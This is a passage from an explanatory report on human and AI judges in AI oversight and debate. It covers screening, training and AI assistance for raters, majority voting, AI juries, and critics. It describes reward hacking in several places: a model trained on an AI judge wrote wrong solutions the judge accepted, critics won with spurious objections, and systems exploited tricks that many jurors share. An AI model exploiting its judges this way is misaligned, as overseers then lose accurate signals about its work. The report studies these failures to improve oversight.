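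A third possibility is that people feel sure when the evidence points to an obvious answer, right or wrong. Carro and colleagues note that confidence can reflect the popularity of an opinion. If so, confident judges would do better than others on Liu's easy stories and worse on the briefcase story, which most people got wrong. The two effects would largely cancel out.

Liu and colleagues have released their data, so anyone can check whether confident judges did better within each story and in the plain debates. A new experiment could give the same judges many debates, some about real facts and some about invented cases, with rhetoric in half of each kind. If confidence predicts accuracy only in debates about real facts, prior knowledge is the likely explanation. If it predicts accuracy in plain debates but not in those with rhetoric, the rhetoric is the cause. Until then, a company should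 filter verdicts by confidence only on questions where its hidden checks show that confident verdicts are more accurate. It should also expect a system in training to learn to do whatever makes judges confident.

### Whose judgment counts

Screening also changes who gets to influence an AI system. Evans and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.29) between social conservatism and receptivity to New Age statements. But if a company hired only the least receptive fifth of applicants on that scale, about 34% of its judges would be more socially conservative than the median applicant, instead of 50%. With the physics scale, where the correlation is 0.18, the figure would be about 40%. Religious belief has a similar correlation with receptivity (0.27), so screening with the New Age scale would reject religious applicants more often than others, which could break the law in countries that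 ban religious discrimination in hiring. Reasoning and vocabulary tests tend to favor people with more education.

Unscreened pools aren't representative either. About 69% of the people Liu and colleagues recruited were under 35, and only 1.5% were 65 or older. But screening such a pool with a politically skewed test makes it even less representative, and may improve accuracy by only a point or two.

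Defenders of screening can answer that factual tasks differ from value judgments. Whether a blood protein is connected to heart attacks doesn't depend on anyone's politics, and patients gain nothing when people who often get the question wrong decide it. When judges decide whether a joke is cruel or how bluntly a doctor should describe a risk, there is no answer key, and selecting people who agree with the researchers gives the researchers' values more weight. On this view, a company should test judges of facts for accuracy and choose judges of values who represent the people the system will affect.

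This reply is right but incomplete, because many comparisons involve both kinds of judgment. One medical answer may be more accurate and the other kinder, and a single verdict on which is better doesn't show how the judge weighed accuracy against kindness. The company could instead have tested judges check the facts and a broad sample of people rate the tone.

Diversity can matter for questions of fact too. In Carro's study, most people who started with a false general belief about a technology still chose the wrong answer after a debate. Judges with similar backgrounds are more likely to share such misconceptions. A work sample is less likely than a receptivity scale to exclude people for reasons unrelated to the job, but it can still select people who make the same mistakes. The company can check whether the applicants who pass tend to get the same debates wrong. If they do, it may do better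 to hire someone with a slightly lower score who gets those debates right.

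## Training and assisting judges

Screening only picks the best applicants, but a company can also try to improve the judges it has. It can warn or teach them, let them practice, change the steps they take before a verdict, or give them an AI assistant. Most trials of such teaching come from research on fake news, and much of the measured benefit comes from people rejecting more of everything, true or false. For people who check AI output, the best-supported remedy is to show them evidence without the AI's verdict, but even that stopped helping once they had more practice.

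### Better judgment or more rejection

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of sound arguments and 60% of hollow ones. One training course lowers these rates to 60% and 36%, and another lowers only the second rate, also to 36%. The two courses would look equally effective in a trial that used only hollow arguments. But the first leaves the judge's sensitivity (d′) almost unchanged, at 0.61 instead of 0.59, while the second roughly doubles it to 1.20. On an even mix of sound and hollow arguments, the first course raises accuracy from 60% to 62% and the second raises it to 72%.

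Strictness has some value when judges approve single answers, but a developer can get the same effect simply by requiring a higher rating for approval. People also aren't always too trusting to begin with. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles with 194,438 participants and found that people were better at recognizing false news as false than true news as true.

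### Warnings and inoculation games

Warning judges is the easiest remedy, but it seems to do little. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025) told raters in several places that an AI assistant's output could mislead them. The raters still followed its wrong verdicts when shown its reasoning too. Knowing a bias by name did not protect Liu and colleagues' judges either. A short message in favor of open-minded thinking may do more. *A simple cognitive vaccine can make you more resistant to misinformation* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which such a message helped people tell real news from fake.

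Inoculation, or "prebunking", shows people weakened examples of misleading tactics before they encounter real ones. In the browser game Bad News, which more than a million people have played, players win followers by spreading misinformation. They learn six techniques, including emotional language and impersonation. In early trials, players rated fake headlines as less reliable after playing.

Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham re-analyzed those trials with signal detection methods and found that players had mostly become stricter about all news. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) lists the results, including those from trials led by Basol, Maertens and Leder, and adds a new trial. The table gives the changes in standard deviations.

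| Trial | People in the trial | Change in sensitivity | Change in strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basol | 198 | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.47 |
| Maertens, first experiment | 118 | 0.12 (not significant) | 1.40 |
| Maertens, second experiment | 110 | 0.20 (not significant) | 0.87 |
| Leder, game only | 2,558 in both Leder groups | −0.05 (not significant) | 0.35 |
| Leder, game and feedback exercises | | 0.06 | 0.16 |
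| Seabrooke and colleagues | 150 | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.10 (not significant) |

The trial by Seabrooke and colleagues followed up an exception, a study in which 1,002 people in India improved their sensitivity by 0.45 standard deviations. Everyone in that study saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the second set may have been easier. When Seabrooke and colleagues gave half of their participants the sets in the opposite order, the improvement disappeared. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* also found that players became stricter, with little if any gain in sensitivity.

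Supporters of inoculation have answered with a larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025). It re-analyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that games and videos both made people better at telling true from false without making them stricter. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 people and found instead that inoculation and media-literacy training made people stricter but no better at telling true from false. In that analysis, accuracy reminders, feedback and lessons about bias changed neither.

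Both analyses are large, so the number of participants can't settle the matter. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the cognitive scientist Tom Stafford writes that the favorable analysis includes only studies by the research group that conducted it. If these studies shared a flaw, such as false headlines that were unrealistically easy to recognize, adding more of them would not correct it. Stafford still found the analysis good enough to improve his opinion of inoculation.

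The case for inoculating a pool of judges is weaker than either side's figures suggest, because an AI system arguing about a drug trial has little use for impersonation or conspiracy theories. Inoculation may also teach people only a narrow skill. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, training in accuracy helped people recognize false statements that favored delay on climate change, by 0.11 standard deviations, but didn't help with false statements on the other side. We also know little about how long any benefit lasts, because 35 of the 42 studies in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* measured the effect immediately.

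### Critical-thinking lessons

In a longer lesson, teachers can let students experience a bias before explaining it. In *A short educational intervention diminishes causal illusions and specific paranormal beliefs*, psychology undergraduates read a vague personality description and, on average, rated how well it fit them above 80 out of 100. The teachers then explained why such descriptions seem accurate. Afterward the students were less likely to see a cause where there was none and held some paranormal beliefs less strongly. This result has the same weakness as a low receptivity score, because it doesn't show whether the students would still recognize a real cause.

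Nobody seems to have established whether such lessons protect people from empty text. The receptivity meta-analysis that Dolan describes lists this as a question for future studies. Interventions against conspiracy beliefs have had modest results. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs* pooled 56 samples with 27,996 people and found an average reduction in these beliefs of 0.16 standard deviations, with large differences between interventions. Checking specific dates, timelines and numbers tended to work better than encouraging general skepticism, according to PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*.

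### Practice with feedback

People can develop good intuitions on the job if they find out quickly when they are wrong. *Blinking on the Bench* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2007) compares a tennis player, who sees at once where each ball lands, with an emergency-room doctor, who rarely learns what happened to a patient after discharge. It argues that trial judges are like the doctor, because appeals are rare, take years, and are often decided on grounds other than whether the judge was right. Among the judges tested, those with more experience did no better on the Cognitive Reflection Test.

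Oversight judges are even worse off, because many of their questions have no known answer. A company can help by telling them the answers to some of its hidden checks, but it can't then reuse those checks with the same judge.

In Jain and colleagues' experiments, raters judged whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. The average rater was right 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% in a later one. Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, although weaker raters may also have dropped out. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether sensitivity rose. If most of the sentences were accurate, for example, raters could have scored higher by accepting more of them.

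The Leder trial gives a cleaner test of feedback. People who played Bad News and then did exercises with feedback became more sensitive, but only by a tiny 0.06 standard deviations. They also became stricter, but by less than half as much as people who only played the game.

Paying judges for accuracy may also help. In *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions*, it was the only remedy that improved sensitivity without changing strictness. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, however, telling half of the participants about a possible £6 bonus made no difference. That bonus was unusual because it depended on whether an AI model could do better by imitating the participant's way of questioning.

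### Written reasons and plain words

Guthrie and colleagues also proposed changing procedure so that judges have more time, write opinions more often, and use checklists. When a written opinion is impractical, a judge could at least state the reasons before announcing the decision. The judge would work like a dermatologist who recognizes a growth at a glance and then checks its features one by one in case the first impression was wrong. These proposals were untested, and Guthrie and colleagues concede that the psychological evidence on giving reasons is mixed, because it makes people deliberate but can make them worse at tasks where intuition works well.

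Trying to explain something also shows people whether they understand it. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth. People think they know how a zipper or a flush toilet works, but rate their understanding lower after trying to write out the steps. A judge who has to restate an argument in plain words might likewise discover that the argument is empty.

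Littrell, Meyers and Fugelsang tested a version of this idea in three studies. Participants rated statements, explained in as much detail as they could what each one meant and why they gave it that rating, and then rated it again. *Explanatory reflection reduces pseudo-profound bullshit receptivity, study finds* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) reports that this lowered ratings of pseudo-profound statements but had no effect on ratings of scientific nonsense or fake headlines. The groups had 112 to 138 people.

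Half of the participants saw the statements attributed to famous or authoritative sources. In some cases, scientific nonsense and fake news attributed to experts were nearly as convincing as true statements from an anonymous source, even after participants had explained them. Littrell thinks reflection helps only when people already know something about the subject or the text looks suspicious. Otherwise they rely on what an expert says, and oversight judges will often see the AI system as the expert.

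These results are discouraging for oversight, where technical language is the usual problem. It is also unclear whether explaining improved people's judgment of pseudo-profound statements or made them stricter in general. Participants rated motivational quotations too, but Kara-Yakoubian doesn't say whether those ratings fell. Since the second rating came right after the explanation, the studies don't show whether the habit would last.

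### AI assistants for human raters

An AI assistant can do some of the checking, but the judge may then trust it instead of checking. Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, explains that average accuracy can hide this over-reliance, because assistance may raise accuracy overall while making raters less accurate than they would be alone whenever the assistant is wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to it.

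Jain and colleagues tested which parts of an AI assistant's work to show people. The assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence level. The study focused on 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower. Its verdicts on these were right only 60.5% of the time. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people, saw different parts of its output or none of it.

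| What raters saw | Raters' accuracy when the AI was right | Raters' accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Only the search results with quotations clearly improved overall accuracy. These raters never saw the model's verdict, but if we count agreement with it as acceptance, their d′ rose from 0.85 to 1.18 and their response bias hardly changed. The quotations seem to have improved their judgment rather than increased their trust in the model. Reasoning and verdicts helped more when the model was right, but did enough harm when it was wrong to cancel the benefit. Showing one group two full reports that argued for opposite verdicts neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because people ignored both.

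In the later round, when the unaided raters had become more accurate, quotations no longer made a measurable difference. Showing raters the assistant's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered their odds of a correct rating by 27%. A company would have to keep testing its assistant as its judges improve.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of help on 191 harder and more varied questions, on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. One kind showed people the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be chance. People had mostly learned to copy the model's correct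 answers, which is of little use for catching its errors.

In the other condition, the model split each question into parts and passed the parts it was unsure of to people. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long stories and by 10 points on factual questions that required a web search. It made no difference on three tests of detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suggest that the parts covered the topic of a conversation rather than whether the AI was being deceptive. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, some participants also received GPT-4's guidance on how to research its own answers, but the guidance gave them no overall advantage.

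### AI-written critiques

A critique points out possible faults in an answer or paper, and the judge decides the verdict. Jain and colleagues cite CriticGPT, a model that was better than individual people at finding faults, although people working with it did no better than the model alone.

Critiques can also make judges think alike. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI-written critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to show that the critique caused the agreement, but if a critique did pull everyone toward the same number, using several judges would help less because their opinions would no longer be independent.

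AI critics have trouble detecting missing information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71, and the seven that every system missed were all deletions. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so a system could have scored well by flagging everything.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs (d′ = 1.13). They caught 51% of the errors where the AI reported something that wasn't there, but only 40% of those where it overlooked something. The errors rarely misled them, though. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases with a planted error, and 17% of those revisions (about 4% of all such cases) went the wrong way. This fits the advice to have judges record their own view before they see the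 AI's.

### A five-question checklist

The remedies above suggest five questions that a judge could answer before giving a verdict. Suppose an AI system argues that a water company's leak sensors have reduced leakage. The first of these two invented paragraphs is hollow, and the second is sound.

> The acoustic telemetry program has materially strengthened network integrity. Across 40 randomly selected districts, sensors captured 2.1 million pressure-wave observations in twelve months, with 99.4% data completeness. This multi-layered diagnostic architecture supports earlier localization of subsurface discharge events. The program has therefore reduced distribution losses.

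> The acoustic telemetry program has materially strengthened network integrity. Across 40 randomly selected districts, distribution losses fell from 21% to 16% of input volume in twelve months, against 21% to 20% in the 40 districts without sensors. This differential is consistent with earlier localization of subsurface discharge events. The program has therefore reduced distribution losses.

In both cases the opponent objects that the winter was mild, so fewer pipes burst.

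| Question | Hollow paragraph | Sound paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| What is claimed? | The sensors reduced leakage. | The sensors reduced leakage. |
| What would be different if it were false? | Nothing in the paragraph. Sensors that saved no water would have sent just as many readings. | Leakage would have changed about equally in both groups of districts. |
| Which sentence carries the evidence? | None. The numbers in the second sentence describe the sensors, not the leaks. | The second. |
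| Can it be said plainly? | "We put in sensors and they sent us a lot of data, so less water leaked." | "Leakage fell by five points where we put in sensors and by one point elsewhere." |
| What did the opponent leave unanswered? | Only the sensor readings, which don't bear on leakage. | The comparison with the other districts, which had the same winter. |

Judges can't tell the two paragraphs apart with the first question, but it helps them identify what the evidence has to be about. The second question helps most. The fourth also helps, because the hollow argument sounds absurd in plain words.

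The fourth question could also make a judge skeptical of everything, because many sound arguments use ideas that a layperson can't put into plain words. A judge who can't restate an argument should answer "I can't tell" or ask for an explanation. The checklist is also limited because it only asks whether the evidence, if true, would support the claim. The second paragraph would pass even if the system had made up the fall from 21% to 16%, so somebody has to verify the figures separately.

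### Which of the questions have been tested

No one appears to have tested the whole list on people who judge AI arguments, and the evidence for its parts is uneven.

- **What is claimed?** Nobody seems to have tested this question alone. Jain and colleagues' assistant split sentences into separate claims, but raters saw the list only together with its reasoning.
- **What would be different if it were false?** The nearest test is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), in which people looked for errors in AI-written plans and drafts. Some of them got "what if" prompts, some got prompts about the plan's assumptions, and others got both or neither. Accuracy was highest with the "what if" prompts and lowest with the assumptions prompts, which did worse than no prompt at all. The analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons, so this is only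 a hint.
- **Which sentence carries the evidence?** Giving raters the evidence helped in Jain and colleagues' study, but finding it in someone else's argument is harder. Littrell names a focus on sources of evidence as something still to try. Among Liu and colleagues' judges, relying on physical evidence helped only where it settled the case.
- **Can it be said plainly?** Littrell's studies come closest, and explaining worked only for pseudo-profound statements.
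- **What did the opponent leave unanswered?** This question seems to be untested. The results on omissions suggest that judges need the reminder, but not that it would work.

A company could test the checklist with matched pairs of sound and hollow arguments. Half of the judges would use the checklist, and the other half would spend the same time answering questions unrelated to the argument, so that extra time alone couldn't explain a difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 72%, the test would need about 240 independent verdicts in each group. The company should compare d′ and response bias as well as accuracy, and repeat the test with new arguments some weeks later, once the checklist has become routine.

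## Combining judges and using AI models as judges

Even well-trained judges make mistakes, so a company can combine several judges' verdicts or use AI models as judges. A majority vote corrects errors that judges make on different questions, but it makes shared errors more frequent. AI judges are cheap and know more than most people, but a skilled advocate can sway them too, and several AI judges often make the same mistakes.

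### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose three judges vote, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has a probability of

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The table gives the results for two kinds of question. On ordinary questions, each judge is right 60% of the time. On the others, the wrong side uses a trick that works on all the judges, and each is right 30% of the time.

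| Questions | One judge | Three judges | Seven judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 64.8% | 71.0% |
| Shared weakness | 30% | 21.6% | 12.6% |

Under the Condorcet jury theorem, as the number of independent judges grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% if each judge is right more than half the time, and 0% if each is right less than half the time. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (2022) describes this result as resting on "a knife's edge".

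A panel's average accuracy can hide how badly it does when a debater uses the trick. Suppose the trick appears in a fifth of debates, and each judge is right 30% of the time in those debates and 67.5% of the time in the rest, or 60% overall. A panel of seven would be right about 70% of the time overall, but only 13% of the time when the trick appears. Training a system on the panel's verdicts would therefore reward the trick more than training it on a single judge's. If the trick appeared in about half of the debates, the panel would be no more accurate overall than one judge.

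Judges who give ratings have the same problem. If their errors have a correlation of ρ with one another, averaging n ratings removes as much error as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, seven judges are worth 2.5 independent judges, and no number of judges is worth more than 3.3.

### Human panels

Carro and colleagues tested voting by grouping 216 of their participants into 72 panels of three. The members of each panel had read the same debate and judged it alone, and the researchers combined their verdicts afterward. The majority was right in 43.1% of panels before the debate and 62.5% after it. With each vote weighted by the person's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both increases were statistically significant (p = 0.028).

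Most of this improvement came from reading the debate. After reading it, individuals in the three debate groups, from which the panels came, were right 58.6% of the time. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach 62.8% by majority vote, almost exactly what the panels achieved. Voting therefore seems to have added about 4 percentage points (pp), although with only 72 panels, the panels' true accuracy could be from about 51% to 74%.

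Voting also widened the accuracy gap between people who began with a true general belief about the technology and people who began with a false one. After a debate, individuals who began with the true belief were right 70% of the time, and those who began with the false one 44%. Panels where most members held the true belief were right 83% of the time, and panels where most held the false one 42%. The gap grew from 26 points to about 42, as expected from the arithmetic of voting when many judges share a misconception.

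The evidence for weighting votes by confidence is thin. Weighting produced the right verdict in 47 panels instead of 45, and it was already two panels ahead before the debate. Whether it helps probably depends on the task. Khan and colleagues found that confidence was a good guide when judges had verified quotations. Verdicts given with at least 75% confidence covered 65% of the questions and were 94% accurate. But in Liu and colleagues' study of detective stories, the most confident judges were right less than half the time, so giving their votes more weight would not have helped.

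Discussion made people more confident but not clearly more accurate. Carro and colleagues had 127 people give their own verdicts on a debate and then talk online in groups of two to four for 3 to 10 minutes. Seven people switched from a right answer to a wrong one and six did the reverse, so accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. Another 105 people each discussed a debate with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be chance, and their confidence rose from 71 to 76. A company that wants a panel's verdict can therefore count the votes without holding a discussion.

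### Panels of AI judges

An AI company can run a thousand copies of a model as judges, but the copies are likely to share the same weaknesses. Carro and colleagues built panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. They instructed some copies to start from the true general belief about a technology and others from the false one. Debate did not reliably improve the panels' votes, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. When three copies had to discuss the question until they agreed, the discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

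The researchers also looked at copies whose answer put them in the minority on their panel after the debate. They compared how often those given the true belief abandoned a right answer with how often those given the false belief abandoned a wrong one. They then repeated the test with diverse panels, which drew on five models and gave each judge a different demographic persona.

| Panel | True-belief minority judges who gave up a right answer | False-belief minority judges who gave up a wrong answer |
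|---|---|---|
| Three identical judges | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven identical judges | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three diverse judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven diverse judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Judges in the identical panels gave way more often when they were right than when they were wrong, while judges in the diverse panels gave way more often when they were wrong, as they should. This difference is statistically clear only for panels of seven, where discussion also raised the diverse judges' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. We can't tell whether the different models or the different personas were responsible. The researchers did not test voting in diverse panels.

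Combining different models does not guarantee that their errors will differ. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, gave small AI models a question, the correct answer and a student's solution, and asked whether the solution was right. The best models agreed with an automatic answer check about 89% of the time. If three such judges made independent errors, their majority would be right about 97% of the time. But when Laddha and colleagues tried every three-model jury from the five best judges, voting added only 0.06 points.

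The models must therefore have failed on nearly the same items, perhaps because the most accurate judges in the study came from two model families, Phi-4 and Qwen 3. Mistakes in the answer check may also have contributed, since they would count against every judge at once. Laddha and colleagues also let judges criticize one another's verdicts and revise their own, which lowered accuracy in every set-up they tested.

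### The case for diverse juries

According to Carro and colleagues' summary, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors by a judge can let a dishonest debater win, and suggests that a diverse jury could reduce the risk. The paper also warns that majority voting preserves a bias that most jurors share.

An invented example shows how combining judges with different weaknesses could help. Suppose three judges decide by majority vote, and misleading arguments come in three styles: jargon, padding and emotional appeals. Each judge is right 30% of the time against one style and 70% of the time against the other two. If all three judges are weak against jargon, the majority is right 78.4% of the time against padding or emotional appeals but only 21.6% of the time against jargon. If each judge is weak against a different style, the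 majority is right 61.6% of the time against every style.

The two juries are almost equally accurate when averaged over the three styles (59.5% and 61.6%). But a system in training can learn to use whichever style works best. It would win most debates against the first jury by using jargon, while no single style would win most debates against the second. The second jury would be less well protected if one argument could combine all three styles and exploit every juror's weakness.

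A jury also cannot supply knowledge that none of its members has. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgment and limited expertise as separate bottlenecks in supervising AI. Different biases can offset each other in a vote. But if no juror knows whether a blood protein is linked to heart attacks, and a confident false claim persuades them all, adding more jurors like them makes the verdict worse.

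Measuring whether two judges have different weaknesses is easier than guessing from their backgrounds. A company can give all of its judges the same hidden checks, see which judges fail the same ones, and avoid putting those judges on the same jury. The checks should include debates in which only the wrong side uses a misleading style, because two judges may differ on ordinary questions and still fall for the same trick.

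### Whether AI judges are harder to fool

In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that people were more accurate than AI judges in every debate and consultancy format they tested. On factual questions, newer AI judges are often far more accurate than people before reading any arguments, because they already know the answers, so they should be assessed by how arguments change their accuracy. Carro and colleagues gave eight AI judges the same debates about science and technology that people had read. The table shows the results for six of them.

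| AI judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Accuracy rose for GPT-5.2 and fell for the other three judges, the small open models Gemma, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant.

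To test whether debate can correct AI judges, the researchers instructed them to start from a false belief. Debate then raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 3.5% to 20.2%, but lowered that of GPT-5.2 from 16.7% to 5.6%. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to abandon it for good reasons. A model that kept the false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

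Some questions have no agreed answer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 real appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales on which the human judges had disagreed. Four AI models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides of each case. Twenty AI judges, some of them the same model with different reasoning settings, then decided between opposing arguments by two different advocates. The advocates were assigned sides at random, so over many trials a judge that ignored the quality of the arguments would choose each advocate about half of the time.

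The stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and more than 90% of the time. A judge should respond to better arguments, so this is not necessarily a fault. Suttle told The Irish Times that there would otherwise be no point in letting the parties argue (*AI ‘judges’ can be ‘very persuadable’, study finds*). But the case was the same whichever side each advocate took, so these judges would favor whoever could afford the better advocate.

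The content of the arguments explains part of the advantage. Suttle and Lillis had advocates compete against copies of themselves and gave one copy a summary of the arguments from the real case. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin.

A low score for persuadability can also mean that a judge can't tell the arguments apart. The researchers checked this by swapping the order of the arguments, which should not affect the decision. In another test, each judge decided a case from the facts alone, then decided it again after reading an argument for the opposite side. The table gives the results for three of the judges.

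| AI judge | Stronger advocate's average win rate | Verdicts that changed when the order changed | Verdicts that changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | about 60% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-chat | about 69% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | about 58% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5-nano's verdict depended on the order of the arguments in more than half of cases, and it usually agreed with the side it was shown when it was shown only one. It looks like the most independent of the three judges by the first measure, but that result resembles the low receptivity score of a person who gives every statement the lowest rating. GPT-5.1 was much steadier, though its verdict still depended on the order in about one case in six. Across all 20 judges, the share of verdicts that changed with the order ranged from 11% to 58%.

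The one-sided test also showed a form of sycophancy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict 11% to 18% of the time when it saw only the opposing argument, but 55% to 66% of the time when a user made the same argument in reply to its first answer. Suttle and Lillis point out that hearing two opposing advocates largely removes this problem, because there is no single user to agree with. This is a reason to prefer debate to consultancy for AI judges, although Carro and colleagues found no advantage for debate with the older Claude Sonnet 4.

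Research proposals have no answer key either, so a company can test an AI judge only by comparing its choices with those of experts. Suppose a judge agrees with the experts on 60 of 100 pairs of proposals. Its true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 50% to 70%, so it may do little better than guessing. With 400 pairs and the same rate, the range would narrow to about 55% to 65%.

A judge that reliably scored below 50% would be worse than a random one, because it would systematically reward the proposals that experts reject. The experts' choices are also opinions about which research is promising, and some may be wrong. Even so, a company that wants AI judges to assess safety research should run a large test of this kind first.

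### When a critic helps a weak judge

Another model can help an AI judge by pointing out faults. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. A second copy of the model, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was right. The comparison condition had no critic.

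In three of the five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge, the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 score by 7 to 16 points. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. In the other two pairings, the critic made no measurable difference. Where it helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Fewer wrong approvals matter in training because each one reinforces such solutions.

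For a pairing to succeed, the critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims. In the successful pairings, judges who reached a correct verdict had nearly always worked through the problem themselves. In one of the failures, judges worked through the problem in 67% to 82% of their correct verdicts without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one. They relied on the critic's opinion and summarized it instead of checking it.

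Five pairings are too few to prove a general rule, and both conditions failed together in the same two pairings, so the study can't show which matters more. Both are still worth checking before relying on a critic, including when the judge is human. A company can measure how often the critic is right when the judge alone is wrong, and how often the judge tests an objection before accepting it.

A single critique produced almost all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing. In the programming tests, a second advocate for the same solution was no substitute for a critic. For these tasks, the shortest good procedure seems to be one answer, one independent critique and one verdict.

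### Training against an AI judge

A judge that does well on a fixed set of answers may do badly once a model is trained on its verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, works like RLHF but uses an AI judge's verdicts. Reward hacking means earning a higher reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better.

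The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve mathematics problems and used the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress. In the first condition, the judge saw only the model's solution. In the second, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of votes in its favor.

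Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less related to the truth. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak. Peak accuracy was also slightly higher, at 74.7% with a critic compared with 72.6% without one. Training on the right answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

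The gain of two percentage points is small, but the stable accuracy is more valuable. If accuracy peaks and then declines during training, a developer needs the right answers to know when to stop. On the tasks where AI judges are most needed, nobody has those answers, so the developer sees only a rising reward and can't tell when accuracy starts to fall.

Debate worked only when the length of critiques was limited. In early experiments without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also stop a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, training with debate probably leads to exploiting the judge by default. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solutions became more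 accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

Even with a limit, training did not make the critic honest. Its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and it often did so early in training but rarely later. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled about the wording of the problem. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic often made false accusations and the judge often believed them. Letting the first player reply then made the judge more reliable. Rebuttals may be useful during training, or with a very weak judge, even though they added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' tests.

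These results come from mathematics problems with a single right answer, which the judge could often work out alone. A judge assessing a safety proposal may have no comparable answer to check against, and a persuasive critic could do more harm there. The judge and the model it supervised were also closely related, whereas people and future AI systems may differ in ways this experiment can't reproduce.

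### Debates that tolerate some human error

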